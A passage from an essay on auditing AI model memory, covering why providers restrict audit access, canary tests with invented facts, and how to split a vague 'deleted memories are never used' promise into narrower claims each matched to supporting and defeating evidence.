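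Providers have good reasons for some of these barriers. Bot detection also stops people who break into accounts or copy content in bulk. An auditor with free access to a memory store could read millions of people's private information without their consent. A provider that handles an access request carelessly could give a user's memories to an abusive partner. The GDPR allows identity checks, and it protects other people's rights when someone asks for a copy of their data. Publishing exactly which chats trigger a safety review could help people avoid one.

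These are strong arguments against open access to real data, but weak ones against testing with invented facts. A provider could register researchers, give them several hundred accounts that its bot detection ignores, and promise not to change the memory software on those accounts without telling them. Auditors could inspect the storage behind the same accounts under a confidentiality agreement, and neither the tests nor the inspection would involve anyone else's data.

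Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require providers to disclose everything about a user that can influence an assistant's future behavior, and to ensure "functional deletion", meaning deleted information no longer appears in answers or in actions such as emails. This would be a clear improvement and is comparatively easy to test. But it would not have covered Amazon's transcripts, which employees used internally. A rule on assistant memory should therefore cover the company's use of information as well as the assistant's.

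### "Deleted memories are never used again"

Suppose a provider states on its help page that deleted memories are never used. Each part of that claim is broader than it looks. "Deleted" could mean that the user pressed a delete button, typed a request to forget something, or turned memory off. "Memories" could mean only saved notes, or also the summaries and chats that contain the same fact. "Used" covers training, debugging and safety reviews as well as answers, and "never" leaves no room for delays or legal orders.

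To accept the sentence as written, an auditor would need all of the following:

- a list of every store that holds remembered information, which the auditor has checked against the system's actual data flows;
- logs showing that searches after each deletion found nothing;
- tests with invented facts in which none came back, by any route;
- a restored backup in which deleted memories stayed deleted;
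- training records showing that no deleted memory went into a later model;
- confirmation that no safety, legal or debugging use remains.

Most providers probably could not meet the last condition. OpenAI, for example, says in its documentation that it keeps a log of deleted memories for safety and debugging, and that it uses context for safety purposes in rare cases, so it could not truthfully publish this sentence.

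Suppose the provider offers a confirmation screen, a log of 40,000 completed deletions, and an audit report on the saved-memory database. It also lets outsiders plant one fact in each of 300 accounts, confirm that the assistant stored it, and press the delete button. None of the facts comes back after 30 days, which puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The provider admits that it keeps backups for 60 days and opens some stored text for safety investigations. The auditor should reject the original sentence, because the provider's own account contradicts it, and propose a narrower one, divided into parts.

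| Proposed wording | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 days after you press Delete on a saved memory, our assistant will stop using it to answer you." | The 300 tests and the log | A canary that returns later, with no other source left |
| "This includes summaries we made from it." | Lineage records, and tests after summaries have updated | A surviving summary that contains the fact |
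| "Chats and files with the same information stay until you delete them." | A test that deletes only the memory | A chat that disappears along with the memory |
| "Backups expire within 60 days." | The backup schedule and an inspection | A backup that is 61 days old |
| "We may keep a copy for safety investigations or when the law requires it, and use it for nothing else." | Written reasons and access records | A product team that opened the copy |
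| "Models we have already trained may keep what they learned." | Training lists with dates | A later model trained on the deleted memory |

So far, the provider's evidence supports only the first row. The audit report covers the saved-memory database, but nobody has examined the summaries, so the provider should not publish the second sentence until someone does. Someone would also need to check the backup schedule and the access records.

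If one of the 300 canaries comes back on day 40 and no remaining chat or file contains it, even the narrower promise is false for at least that account. The provider would have to find the surviving copy, explain why its log recorded the deletion as complete, and repeat the test with new facts before making that promise again.
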